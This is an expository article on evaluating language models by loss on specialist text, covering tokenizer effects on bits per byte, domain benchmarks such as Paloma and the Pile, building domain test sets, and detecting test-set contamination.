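bits per byte of an untrained model = tokens per byte × log₂(vocabulary size)

A token count, a byte count and the vocabulary size are enough to calculate the bits per byte of an untrained model that gives every token equal probability. In the invented comparison of models A and B, with vocabularies of 50,257 and 100,000 tokens, A would score 0.25 × 15.6 = 3.90 bits per byte before training and B would score 0.20 × 16.6 = 3.32. B's score is 0.58 bits per byte lower (better) because of the tokenizer alone.

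As a vocabulary grows, the text splits into fewer tokens, but each token takes more bits to encode. Schaeffer and Koyejo trained byte-pair tokenizers of many sizes on several kinds of text and calculated the untrained score for each.

| Text | Vocabulary size with the lowest score | Lowest score | Score at the largest size tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| English web text | 24,114 | 3.24 | 3.93 |
| French | 26,977 | 3.32 | 3.97 |
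| Code | 8,271 | 4.25 | 5.37 |
| Hindi | 504 | 2.58 | 4.52 |
| Russian | 117,360 | 1.83 | 1.96 |

The largest vocabulary size was 262,144 for Hindi and 1,048,576 for the others. On Chinese, the score was still falling slightly at the largest size. On English, each token covered 13% more text at the largest size than at the best size but took 37% more bits, so the score was worse.

Tokenizers with the same vocabulary size can still give different scores in bits per byte. *SuperBPE*, a tokenizer from Liu, Hayase and colleagues (2025), first learns ordinary tokens and then adds tokens that span several words, such as "by the way". It splits the 40-byte sentence "By the way, I am a fan of the Milky Way." into 7 tokens, while ordinary byte-pair encoding produces 13. If both vocabularies have 200,000 entries, an untrained model scores 3.08 bits per byte on this sentence with *SuperBPE* and 5.72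 with the ordinary tokenizer. On a large English corpus, Schaeffer and Koyejo found a gap of 0.88 bits per byte between two 200,000-token tokenizers that Liu and colleagues had released.

The gap exists because the tokenizer has been trained even though the model hasn't. Byte-pair encoding turns frequent strings into single tokens, so choosing tokens at random is more likely to produce common strings than choosing bytes at random. A tokenizer that cut text into blocks of two or three bytes would provide no such advantage, and its untrained models would always score exactly 8 bits per byte. *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) proves that, with a suitable tokenizer, even a model that predicts from token frequencies alone, without context, can come close to the best possible loss on certain kinds of artificial text.

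### Why no metric can meet all three conditions

One might hope for a better metric that removes this head start and keeps the advantages of bits per byte. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that none exists. They consider three conditions:

1. For any given tokenizer, only a model that matches the true distribution of texts gets the best expected score.
2. If two models agree on the probability of every possible text, their scores are equal too, even if they use different tokenizers.
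3. Untrained models get the same score whatever their tokenizer.

The proof needs two reversible tokenizers, A and B, whose untrained models give texts different probabilities. It then goes as follows:

- Suppose that the texts really do come from the distribution of the untrained model with tokenizer A. By the first condition, that model gets a better score than any other model with tokenizer A that makes different predictions.
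- Because tokenizer A is reversible, some model that uses it can copy the predictions of the untrained model with tokenizer B. The copy makes the wrong predictions for these texts, so its score is worse than that of untrained A.
- By the second condition, the copy gets the same score as untrained B, because they make the same predictions.
- Untrained A therefore has a better score than untrained B, which contradicts the third condition.

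Suppose there are only two possible texts. Untrained model A gives them probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, and untrained model B gives them 1/4 and 3/4. If the texts appear with A's probabilities, the average loss is 0.81 bits for A and 1.60 bits for B. A metric that scored the two models equally would omit a real difference in how well they predict the texts.

The formal version also requires that all texts have the same length and that the untrained models put all their probability on standard segmentations. The copy in the second step may need a larger model than anyone would build. The result therefore rules out a universally fair metric but doesn't show how unfair a particular comparison will be.

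Each metric gives up at least one condition and so answers a different question.

| Metric | Conditions it meets | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 1 | How hard is each model's next token to predict, on average? |
| Bits per byte | 1 and 2 | Which tokenizer and model together encode the text in fewer bits? |
| Bits per byte minus the untrained score | 1 and 3 | How far has each model improved on its own tokenizer's starting point? |

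The final score and the improvement during training can rank models differently. After training, model A scores 0.793 bits per byte and model B scores 0.750, so B encodes the text in fewer bits. But A has improved by 3.11 since the start of training and B by only 2.57. The improvement might matter to someone studying how much a model learns from its training data, but someone choosing between the finished models would want B, at least for predicting this text.

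### Unigram-normalized loss

Another proposed remedy compares each model with a unigram model, which predicts every token from its overall frequency and ignores the context. Roh, Oh and Lee introduced the idea in 2020 for models with different vocabulary sizes. Tao and colleagues turned it into a loss in 2024 and used it to study how large a vocabulary should be. At each position, the calculation divides the model's probability for the actual token by that token's overall frequency. The averaged result is:

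unigram-normalized loss = model's loss per token − unigram model's loss per token

A good model has a negative value, and lower is better. Schaeffer and Koyejo rewrite the formula to show that it still depends on the tokenizer. With losses in bits, it equals:

bytes per token × (model's bits per byte − unigram model's bits per byte)

Suppose two models both score 0.75 bits per byte, and the unigram model for each tokenizer scores 2.25. Each model improves on its unigram model by 1.5 bits per byte. If one tokenizer averages 4 bytes per token and the other 5, their unigram-normalized losses are −6.0 and −7.5 bits per token. The second model looks better only because its tokens are longer, which is the same problem that made loss per token unsuitable.

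To support the metric, Tao and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character across their training runs. Schaeffer and Koyejo read the 56 points off the published chart and grouped them by model size, from 33 million to 1.13 billion non-vocabulary parameters. Larger models do better on both metrics, so mixing the sizes produces a high correlation even if the metrics rank tokenizers differently. Among models of the same size, the correlation ranged from −0.61 to +0.48. When Schaeffer and Koyejo subtracted each size's average from both metrics, the overall correlation was 0.057.

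The two metrics also led to different choices of vocabulary size. Bits per character was lowest at the largest vocabulary tested, 96,256 tokens, for every model size. Unigram-normalized loss was lowest between 10,240 and 48,128 tokens. An evaluator checking whether two metrics agree on closely matched models should therefore compare them within one model size.

### How much of the head start survives training

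The available evidence suggests that the large gaps between untrained models mostly disappear after training. The clearest test comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained two 8-billion-parameter models with the same vocabulary size, amount of computation and context length in bytes. Only the tokenizer's training method differed. Before training, the *SuperBPE* tokenizer has the 0.88 advantage that Schaeffer and Koyejo measured. After training, the *SuperBPE* model scored 0.7482 bits per byte and the ordinary one 0.7465, which put the ordinary model 0.2% ahead. The two gaps were measured on different English texts, but that can hardly explain such a large change.

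This is because an untrained model has a high loss on each of the three tokens in "by the way", while a trained model has learned that "way" is very likely after "by the", so the extra tokens add little to its total loss. Liu and colleagues observe that words inside such fixed expressions have a very low loss in ordinary models. Through training, an ordinary model thus learns the fixed expressions that are built into the *SuperBPE* tokenizer.

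An older experiment, in an appendix to *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (Hutchins, Schlag and colleagues, 2022), covers a much wider range of vocabularies. They trained one model design with 12 different vocabularies on PG19, a collection of books published before 1919. They report token counts and bits per token, and the single-byte model's token count gives the size of the text, 41,288,269 bytes. These figures are enough to calculate bits per byte before and after training. The table shows the single-byte model and the vocabularies they built with SentencePiece from the PG19 training books.

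| Vocabulary size | Tokens in the test set (millions) | Untrained bits per byte | Trained bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (single bytes) | 41.3 | 8.00 | 0.960 |
| 512 | 18.1 | 3.95 | 0.933 |
| 1,000 | 15.9 | 3.83 | 0.952 |
| 4,000 | 12.6 | 3.66 | 0.924 |
| 8,000 | 11.6 | 3.63 | 0.921 |
| 32,000 | 10.2 | 3.71 | 0.904 |
| 64,000 | 9.9 | 3.81 | 0.899 |
| 96,000 | 9.7 | 3.89 | 0.894 |
| 128,000 | 9.6 | 3.96 | 0.894 |

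The 8,000-token vocabulary has the best score before training, 0.33 ahead of the 128,000-token vocabulary, but is 0.027 behind it after training. The single-byte model starts 4.04 behind the largest vocabulary and finishes 0.066 behind, so less than 2% of that gap remains. The untrained gap does not predict the size or direction of the final gap.

The differences that remain after conversion have causes besides how the text is split. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so models with longer tokens saw more text. They could also look further back, because every model's attention window was 512 tokens, which is 512 bytes for the single-byte model but about 2,200 bytes for the model with a 128,000-token vocabulary. A larger vocabulary also adds parameters. All three differences favour the larger vocabularies. Some SentencePiece settings also merge spaces or remove line breaks,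 which would make the scores in the table slightly too low relative to the single-byte model's.

Trained models' scores differ by only 1.1% across vocabularies of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. A badly suited tokenizer can have a larger effect. Meister trained many models on the same documents in the same order, with different tokenizers. In Schaeffer and Koyejo's analysis of the results, the model with one tokenizer scored 0.840 bits per byte on held-out text, 12% above the next highest score of 0.749. That tokenizer removes a space at the start of each text, but it isn't clear that this caused the high score. These experiments mostly used general text or tokenizers built for the test domain. A general-purpose tokenizer might worsen a model's score more on medical or legal text, where it splits many terms into fragments.

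Hutchins and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer is part of the model, and that per-word or per-character comparisons are valid only between models with the same tokenizer. This rule is sensible for testing a new model design, since a change of tokenizer could hide an improvement or be mistaken for one, but it is too strict for comparing finished models. Anyone who downloads a base model also gets its tokenizer, so if the tokenizer helps the model predict medical text, that help is part of the model's performance. Bits per byte measures the model and tokenizer together as a true code length. Schaeffer and Koyejo accept this use of the score and object only to using it to answer other questions, such as which model does better on tasks.

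A lower score on the same medical text therefore shows that one model and its tokenizer together predict the text better, but not that the model had better training data or a better design, especially if the difference is only 1% or 2%. Models that have had little training, such as early checkpoints or small trial runs, call for more caution because more of the tokenizer's initial advantage may remain.

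## Choosing text that covers the domain

A tokenizer usually shifts a comparison by a percent or two, but the choice of text can reverse it. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) reports scores for several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3 on held-out text from the 22 parts of its collection. Ada, the smallest GPT-3 model tested, had 0.963 bits per byte on the whole collection, 8% lower than the largest GPT-2's 1.047. GPT-2 was ahead on PubMed abstracts, with 0.781 against ada's 0.813, but ada was ahead on full biomedical papers, with 0.863 against 0.904. Choosing by the overall score would therefore give the wrong model for abstracts, and even "biomedical text" is too broad a category to establish which model is better.

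### Why a mixed corpus cannot stand for one field

The score on a mixed corpus is an average weighted by each field's share of the text. US court opinions make up 6.1% of the Pile. If a model's loss on them fell by 10%, a large improvement, its loss on the whole Pile would fall by less than half a percent.

Models with similar scores on general text can also be far apart on specialist text. Gao and colleagues trained three models of the same design, with 1.3 billion parameters each, on about 40 gigabytes of text. One model's text came from the Pile, another's from CC-100, a filtered set of web pages, and the third's from unfiltered English web pages. Both web sets come from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. These are some of the scores in bits per byte:

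| Test text | Trained on the Pile | Trained on filtered web pages | Trained on unfiltered web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.999 | 1.087 | 1.029 |
| Patent backgrounds | 0.673 | 0.877 | 0.846 |
| PubMed abstracts | 0.731 | 1.019 | 0.972 |
| Court opinions | 0.698 | 1.022 | 0.947 |
| Biomedical papers | 0.633 | 1.131 | 0.912 |
| Code from GitHub | 0.560 | 1.651 | 0.930 |

On web pages, the filtered-web model scores 9% higher (worse) than the Pile model. On court opinions it scores 46% higher, on biomedical papers 79% higher, and on code almost three times as high. Part of the Pile model's lead comes from training on other documents from the same sources and in the same format, so these gaps probably overstate the difference in what the models learned about law or medicine.

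Comparing one model's scores across domains doesn't reveal its weak fields, because some text is easier to predict than other text. The largest GPT-3 scored 0.620 on PubMed abstracts and 0.624 on OpenWebText2, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to. It looks equally good at both. Gao and colleagues corrected for difficulty by using their Pile-trained model, which had seen both kinds of text, as a yardstick:

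relative weakness = (GPT-3 on the domain − GPT-3 on OpenWebText2) − (yardstick on the domain − yardstick on OpenWebText2)

The yardstick model scored 0.731 bits per byte on abstracts and 0.994 on OpenWebText2, a difference of 0.263. GPT-3's scores differed by only 0.004, so its relative weakness on abstracts is about 0.26 bits per byte. On one of the Pile's book collections, which resembles GPT-3's training data, the weakness is 0.001. The correction is rough because the yardstick model is much smaller than GPT-3, and a larger model may gain more on some kinds of text than on others.

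### Paloma's sources and domains

*Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that measures loss separately on each of 546 domains of English text and code. Its text comes from 16 existing datasets, called sources. The token counts below cover the validation and test sets together.

| Source | Text | Domains | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Web pages from April 2019 | 1 | 2.0 |
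| mC4-en | Web pages up to August 2022 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | Web pages up to June 2023 | 1 | 2.0 |
| WikiText-103 | Selected Wikipedia articles | 1 | 0.5 |
| Penn Treebank | *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1989 | 1 | 0.2 |
| RedPajama | Web pages, books, papers, code, Wikipedia, questions and answers | 7 | 1.4 |
| Dolma | Web pages, books, papers, code, Wikipedia, Reddit | 6 | 6.0 |
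| M2D2 S2ORC | Academic papers, by field | 167 | 33.4 |
| M2D2 Wikipedia | Wikipedia articles, by topic | 49 | 9.8 |
| C4-100-domains | The websites with the most pages in C4 | 99 | 19.6 |
| Dolma-100-subreddits | Posts from the largest Reddit forums | 100 | 19.4 |
| Dolma-100-programming-languages | Code, by language | 100 | 20.0 |
| TwitterAAE | Tweets in African-American and White-aligned English | 2 | 1.4 |
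| Manosphere | Masculinist forums, 2006–2019 | 9 | 2.0 |
| Gab | Posts from an alt-right social network, 2016–2018 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 4chan | Posts from its politics board, 2016–2019 | 1 | 2.0 |

The domains come from existing labels, such as a paper's subject category, a page's web address, the name of a Reddit forum or a file's extension. An earlier group had labeled the tweets using a statistical model based on location and census data. Reusing labels makes it practical to have hundreds of domains, but some of them overlap. The 167 academic domains include both whole fields and their subfields, and academic papers also appear in RedPajama and Dolma. Magnusson and colleagues count all 546 domains as distinct for simplicity.

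Evaluators often sample a corpus uniformly, which leaves rare domains with very little text. Magnusson and colleagues instead drew documents from each domain until they had about 100,000 tokens for validation and another 100,000 for testing. For sources without separate domains, they aimed for 1 million tokens per set. To choose these sizes, they used the open model Pythia-1.4B to score 20 random samples of C4 at each size they tried. The scores varied less with larger samples and as the model's training progressed. The researchers assumed that other domains would behave like C4, which may not hold for sources with long documents, such as books, where some domains contain only a few dozen documents.

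### Five rules for a fair comparison

Magnusson and colleagues set out five rules, mainly for researchers who train their own models, so an outsider with a finished model can follow only some of them.

| Rule | What it controls | Method in Paloma | Can an outsider apply it to a finished model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decontamination | The advantage of having trained on the test text | Removal of every training document that shares a paragraph with the test text | No, but an outsider can search public training data or choose newer text |
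| Training data order | The effect of which text a model saw most recently | The same shuffled order for every model trained on a corpus | No |
| Sample size per domain | Random variation in the score | An equal token target for each domain | Yes |
| Vocabulary | Differences in what each model has to predict | One tokenizer for all models, or bits per byte where that is impossible | Only through bits per byte |
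| Evaluation format | How much earlier text each prediction can use | Separate scoring of each document, with long ones cut into pieces that don't overlap | Yes |

The decontamination rule compares whole paragraphs and ignores those shorter than 13 words, which could match by coincidence. The share of documents it removed ranged from 0.002% in mC4-en to 2.8% in the Pile. Code consists mostly of short lines that are often repeated, so Magnusson and colleagues did not decontaminate it and left it out of their overall comparison.

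Developers usually join shuffled documents together and cut the result into blocks of fixed length. Models therefore see the same blocks in the same order only if they share a tokenizer and a block length as well as the document order.

The evaluation format can affect perplexity as much as the sample does. When each document was scored separately, the fully trained Pythia-1.4B had a perplexity of 16.18 on samples of 40 million tokens from C4, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across four samples. When documents were joined into full-length blocks, the perplexity was 20.07 and the standard deviation was 3.25. Magnusson and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the random seeds also differed between the two tests.

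They ask researchers whose comparison breaks one of the rules to report that as a limitation. They also recommend stating each model's parameter count and number of training tokens, since a lower loss may only reflect a larger training budget.

### Six models that differ in their training text

Magnusson and colleagues trained six 1-billion-parameter models, each on about 150 billion tokens from a different corpus, to isolate the effect of the training corpus. Three of the corpora, C4, mC4-en and Falcon RefinedWeb, contain only text from Common Crawl. The others, Dolma, RedPajama and the Pile, mix web pages with sources such as books, papers and code. The models share a design, a tokenizer and nearly all their training settings. Batch sizes differed by about 3% because the models ran on two kinds of hardware. There was only one run per corpus, so the results don't show how much chance contributed.

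The three models trained only on Common Crawl have extreme losses on a few domains. The C4 model's perplexity reached 391,171 on RedPajama's arXiv papers, far worse than the roughly 50,000 of an untrained model. Those papers contain a great deal of LaTeX, the typesetting code in which many scientists write. On the academic papers in Dolma, the C4 model's perplexity was 14. The Falcon RefinedWeb and mC4-en models had perplexities of 21,652 and 1,409 on files in Max, a programming language for music.

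Magnusson and colleagues suggest that these models never saw such text because one set of cleaning rules had removed it from their only source. For models trained on mixed corpora, the gaps varied less across domains and over the course of training. However, the spikes mostly show that a web-only model can fail on formats such as LaTeX or an obscure programming language. They are weak evidence about medical or legal prose, for which the scores on the Pile's biomedical papers and court opinions are more useful.

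Magnusson and colleagues acknowledge that Paloma's overall perplexity also favours the models trained on mixed corpora, because most of its domains come from outside Common Crawl. A benchmark that followed the proportions of a typical training corpus would consist mostly of web pages and give the web-only models a better overall score.

### Frequent words account for most of the loss

Even within one domain, average loss is a poor measure of how well a model predicts specialist vocabulary. On text from the 100 largest websites in C4, about 5% of vocabulary entries account for roughly half of Pythia-7B's total loss. Frequent tokens are easier to predict than rare ones on average, but they occur so often that their losses add up to more. A model can therefore improve its score on medical text mainly by predicting common words better.

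Pythia-7B had a lower perplexity than Pythia-1B on every domain, but the smaller model predicted some vocabulary entries better. The share of such entries ranged from 8.5% on the C4 websites to 32.1% on the tweets. Most were rare tokens, whose averages are noisy, but one was the word "I", which occurred 14,703 times in one source.

Reid, Zhong and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in *M2D2* when they trained GPT-2 further on particular fields. They listed the 1,000 words whose probabilities changed most and counted how many were specific to the field. When they trained a model adapted to computer science further on computational linguistics, 32% of the words were specific to the field. Between closely related fields, such as statistics and computer science, the figure was 12%, and the words that changed most included "the".

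An evaluator who cares about specialist terms should report the loss on them as well as the usual average. Paloma's software records the average loss for each vocabulary entry, which can be compared across models if they share a tokenizer. If they don't, the evaluator can list the terms in advance and add up each model's loss over the tokens in each term.

### Domains improve at different rates

Magnusson and colleagues also measured how quickly each domain's loss fell as training went from about 20 billion to 150 billion tokens:

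rate of improvement = (ln of starting loss − ln of final loss) ÷ log₁₀(final tokens ÷ starting tokens)

The result is the approximate proportional drop in loss for each tenfold increase in training text. In the median comparison, the most improved domain improved 1.57 times as fast as the least improved one, or 1.94 times as fast without the C4 and mC4-en models. With more training, those two models got worse on 65 and 43 domains respectively, while the other four models had only six such cases in total. A model may improve slowly on a domain because it already predicts that text well. For one of the six models, the part of the Pile that improved least was a set of mathematics problems, but the model's perplexity there was lower than on the part that improved most.

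Increasing the number of parameters produced a similar spread. Pythia models improved on every domain as they grew from 160 million to 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, but they improved about twice as fast on the most improved domain as on the least improved.

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, looked at whether such gaps close as models grow. They trained 255 models, 85 on each of three corpora, using between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ arithmetic operations per model. Loss normally falls as a power of the amount of computation, so the ratio of the losses on two kinds of text is also a power law:

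loss on domain ÷ loss on reference text = γ × computation^Δβ

The constant γ depends partly on how predictable each kind of text is. The exponent Δβ shows whether the gap changes with scale. If Δβ is 0.01, for example, the ratio rises by 2.3% for every tenfold increase in computation. If Δβ is negative, the domain catches up.

Losses on different academic subjects converged as compute increased. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects, models trained on the openly licensed Common Pile started with a loss 29% worse in the humanities than in science and engineering. With 100 times more compute, all the subject groups were within 5% of each other. For models trained on DCLM, a corpus of filtered web pages, the humanities gap shrank from 21% to 12%. A substantial gap therefore remained in a group that includes law, a field that matters to many evaluators.

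More computation narrowed the gap between US English and some regional varieties but widened it for others. Held and colleagues scored written English from 11 places in bits per byte, with US English as the reference. For every tenfold increase in computation, Canada's gap narrowed by 0.3% to 0.5%, while Nigeria's widened by 0.3% to 0.8% and Sri Lanka's by 0.5% to 0.9%. Singapore's barely changed. The Common Pile models at first predicted Singapore's English less well than Nigeria's, but this reversed at 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. The gap tended to close faster for places with more English speakers online (a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84), probably because they contribute more of the training text.

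The regional result is the better guide to domain loss because it comes from running text. The MMLU result is for loss on exam answers, so it doesn't show that loss on court opinions or medical papers would converge too. Held and colleagues' models were also small. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, each of Paloma's six models took about 9 × 10²⁰ operations to train, nine times as many as Held and colleagues' largest runs. Measuring loss on a field's text at the scale of interest is safer than extrapolating from small models or from the gap on general text.

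### How well the existing sets cover specialist fields

Paloma's 546 domains include very little law and only a modest amount of medicine. The following table compares its labelled domains with those of the Pile and the full M2D2 dataset. General web text in all three contains some material from every field, but that material is not labelled by field.

| Field | Paloma | The Pile | M2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
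| Medicine | Seven Wikipedia health domains, pages from the US agency that runs PubMed Central, papers on medical physics | 90 GiB of biomedical papers, 19 GiB of abstracts, 1.9 GiB of grant summaries | 761 MB of Wikipedia health articles, papers on medical physics |
| Law | A legal advice forum, pages from Google Patents | 51 GiB of US court opinions, 23 GiB of patent backgrounds | None |
| Biology | Papers on quantitative biology, Wikipedia biology articles | Part of the biomedical text | 1.9 GB of papers on quantitative biology, Wikipedia biology articles |
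| Chemistry | Papers on chemical physics | No separate part | Papers on chemical physics |
| Security | Papers on cryptography and security | No separate part | Papers on cryptography and security |

The Pile's figures are for the full collection. Its test set is 0.1% of that, which is still over a gibibyte, with tens of megabytes each of abstracts and court opinions. Each of Paloma's specialist domains has only about 100,000 tokens per set. An early version of Paloma included the Pile, but Magnusson and colleagues removed it because access restrictions prevented them from redistributing it. This left Paloma with no domain of court opinions and none devoted to PubMed text.

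M2D2 is the source of Paloma's academic and Wikipedia domains. Reid and colleagues organised 8.5 billion words into 145 domains, using the subject categories of Wikipedia and of the preprint server arXiv. Physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post most of their papers on arXiv, so M2D2 has 12 branches of physics but no clinical medicine. For testing, Reid and colleagues used only pages that belong to a single domain, which would exclude an article on biotechnology because it falls under both biology and engineering. This rule keeps test pages out of the other domains' training sets, but it leaves out work that crosses fields. The released files run documents together without marking where each one starts, so Magnusson and colleagues had to treat the text of each domain as one long document.

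M2D2 also provides evidence that a text's source can matter more than its subject. Reid and colleagues adapted a small GPT-2 to one field at a time and compared the perplexities:

| Test text | Adapted to the same field and source | Adapted to the same field in the other source | Adapted to other fields in the same source (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics papers | 9.2 | 19.6 | 15.1 |
| Physics papers | 17.1 | 29.6 | 25.8 |
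| Philosophy papers | 24.4 | 33.4 | 42.4 |
| Wikipedia on mathematics | 18.3 | 29.6 | 22.7 |
| Wikipedia on natural science | 20.8 | 31.5 | 22.9 |

Reid and colleagues found that a model adapted to other kinds of academic papers predicted physics papers better than one adapted to Wikipedia's science articles. Adapting to other papers worked better in eight of their ten comparisons. The exceptions were papers on art and philosophy, which may differ more in style from the other papers. A model's loss on Wikipedia's health articles is therefore weak evidence of how well it predicts medical journals, and even weaker evidence for patient records.

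A smaller set has become a convenient choice for reporting a single score. Wang and colleagues compared their byte-level and subword models on the validation set that the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) used while training its open model OLMo 3. It contains 18,523 documents from C4, Dolma, M2D2's academic papers, the Pile, WikiText-103 and the International Corpus of English. Nearly all of these sources appeared in some version of Paloma. The Pile documents can include PubMed and court opinions, but a single average over the whole set hides how a model performs on them. The set suits a developer checking that training is going well, but an evaluator interested in law would have to separate the legal documents first.

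All of these collections are old. The Pile dates from 2020, C4's web pages from April 2019, and even Paloma's most recent source stops in June 2023. Reid and colleagues published M2D2 in 2022 without saying when its papers were collected. A model released in 2026 has probably trained on much of this text, and none of it covers recent drugs, court rulings or software vulnerabilities.

### Building a domain set

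In AI2's *Dataset Card for Paloma*, Magnusson and colleagues write that no one group of researchers can prescribe every domain worth testing. They encourage people from other disciplines to choose text for their own purposes. Choosing text doesn't require knowing how language models work. The following procedure is based on the strengths and gaps of the existing sets.

Before seeing any scores, the evaluator should write down what the model is for and which documents that involves. "Medicine" is too vague. A hospital choosing a base model to train for summarising patient records should test on discharge summaries, physicians' notes and radiology reports, while a company that wants a model to search the medical literature should test on abstracts and full papers. Even within the literature, ada's results show that one model can score better on abstracts and another on full papers.

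Each kind of document should come from several sources, with a separate score for each source. Court opinions could come from federal and state courts, and contracts from more than one public register. If one model leads on every source, its advantage is probably related to the field, whereas a model that leads on only one may just have learned that source's layout. Some of the text should be newer than all the models.

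The next step is to remove boilerplate, which is text that recurs in many documents and has little to do with the field, such as licence notices, website menus and page headers. Suppose a licence notice makes up 10% of every article, and two models both score 0.75 bits per byte on the rest. One was trained on many copies of the notice and scores 0.05 on it, while the other scores 0.50. Their totals are 0.680 and 0.725, a gap of almost 7%, even though they predict the rest of the text equally well.

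However, cleaning with a general web filter can remove chemical formulas, case citations and LaTeX equations, which specialists read and write every day. The evaluator should keep whatever the model would encounter in use, clean the text once for all models, and count the bytes afterwards. Reading a few documents from each source also helps. Magnusson and colleagues found that an earlier benchmark's version of the tweets had turned every emoji into a string of hexadecimal codes, which an average score would not have revealed.

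The evaluator should fix the amount of text per source in bytes rather than tokens, and set a minimum number of documents. At the Pile's average of about 3.4 bytes per GPT-2 token, Paloma's target of 100,000 tokens is about 340 kilobytes. Judging by the average document lengths in the Pile, that would cover about 255 PubMed abstracts, but only 22 court opinions or 11 full biomedical papers, and 11 papers are too few to represent medicine. A few hundred documents per source is a more reasonable minimum, and the evaluator can cut very long ones to a fixed length so they don't use up the allowance.

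Document length also affects the score. Magnusson and colleagues found high perplexities on Gab's short posts and lower ones on 4chan's long threads, mostly because a model has little earlier text to predict from in a short post. Sources whose documents differ greatly in length should therefore stay separate. The evaluator can check that the sample is large enough by drawing several samples of the same size and seeing whether the difference between the models stays the same.

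The evaluator should publish the cleaning program and a list of the documents with their sources, dates and sizes. If copyright or privacy rules out publishing the text, the evaluator can publish each file's identifier and checksum (a short code that changes if the file does), so that anyone with access to the files can confirm they have the same versions. The list should also include any sources the evaluator tried and dropped, with the reasons, because leaving out an inconvenient source is an easy way to change which model ranks first.

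## Making sure the models have not seen the text

Publishing an evaluation corpus lets other people check a comparison, but it also means developers of later models will collect the text. Contamination is the presence of evaluation text, or near copies of it, in a model's training data. A contaminated model has a lower loss on those documents than on equally difficult ones it has never seen, so its score overstates how well it would predict new documents in the field.

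### How much contamination lowers the loss

Training on a passage raises the probability the model gives to it. After enough repetitions, the model can reproduce the passage word for word, and the passage then adds almost nothing to the total loss.

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) reports how near copies of test texts in the training data affected the scores of Transformer-XL, a published model that its developers trained and tested on short news texts. Its perplexity was 10.11 on test texts with a near copy and 23.58 on the others. The official score, which mixes the two, was 21.77, so the copies lowered the reported perplexity by 8% and the loss by 2.5%. Because text that people copy might also be easier to predict, the researchers trained small models on web pages with and without the duplicates. The models scored about the same on pages that had no copies,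 but on pages that did, the models trained without duplicates had significantly higher perplexities.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, controlled the number of copies. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. For each number of copies, they fitted a curve to the loss on the solutions:

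loss = E + C₀ × compute^(−α)

E, the loss that the curve approaches with unlimited computation, was 3.594 without contamination and 0.035 with 316 copies. With a single copy, almost all the models already had a loss below 3.594, which no amount of computation would achieve on clean data if the curve is right. They had memorized the wording rather than learned mathematics. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to the level of the uncontaminated models.

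The effect of one copy is probably much smaller in a current model. MATH has about 1.4 million tokens, which is 0.02% of the training text of the largest model in the experiment but only 0.000014% of a 10-trillion-token corpus. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that training heavily contaminated models on more fresh text raised their loss on the test. But the evidence that more training text dilutes the effect is mixed. *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (2025) reports that when 82 books were added to the training data, the advantage on sentences from those books stayed roughly the same as the total amount of training text grew. The advantage was greatest for the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that test questions repeated 144 times still had a measurable effect on accuracy after a long period of further training. Repeated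 text is therefore a greater concern than a single copy.

### Why removing exact copies is not enough

A developer can search the training data for evaluation text and delete it before training. The simplest search looks for exact matches. Magnusson and colleagues matched whole paragraphs this way for Paloma, but an exact search misses a paragraph if even one character has changed.

Near copies are common on the web. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* describes two airline advertisements that differ only in the cities, dates and number of flights, and a news report that appears on two sites with different opening words. In C4, 4.6% of the validation documents had a near copy in the training set, although its creators had already removed repeated passages. In a collection of news articles, the figure was 14.4%.

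Excluding a website doesn't solve the problem either, because other sites may have copied its text. Falcon RefinedWeb leaves out every page from Wikipedia's own site, but *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) found copies of Wikipedia articles in it that came from other sites. Near copies may be almost as harmful as exact ones. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites an estimate that they contribute 0.8 times as much to memorization.

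It is better to search for partial overlap. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes how one language model was developed, gives a rule that removes a training document if it contains at least 30% of the distinct 13-token sequences in any evaluation sample. A 300-token abstract has 288 such sequences, and changing one token breaks at most 13 of them, so a copy would need at least 16 well-spaced changes to avoid removal. A thorough paraphrase or a translation would still be missed, but it would probably lower the loss much less than an exact copy would, because the model would have memorized different wording.

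Few developers describe their methods in this much detail. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) surveyed releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, AI2, Google, DeepSeek and Qwen. Every method the developers named compares strings of text. Newer releases either don't mention the subject or refer readers to older releases.

### What an outsider can check

An outsider can't remove text from a finished model's training data and usually can't search that data, but can search public collections of web text, which many developers use. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a tool for this purpose, takes every 50-character string that starts at a new word in the evaluation text and counts how many occur in the collection. It labels a text clean if fewer than 20% do and dirty if at least 80% do. A match shows that the text was available to developers but not that a particular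 model trained on it, and a clean result doesn't rule out a copy in private data.

A low loss on one document is very weak evidence that the model trained on it, because, as *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, easy text also has a low loss. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) tested whether perplexity could separate documents that Pythia-12B had trained on from unseen ones in the same part of the Pile. The score was the chance that perplexity ranked a random training document as more familiar than a random unseen one, so guessing would score 50%. Scores on nine parts, including court opinions and code, ranged from 47% to 52%. This fits the idea that a document seen once or twice in a large training run has little detectable effect on the model.

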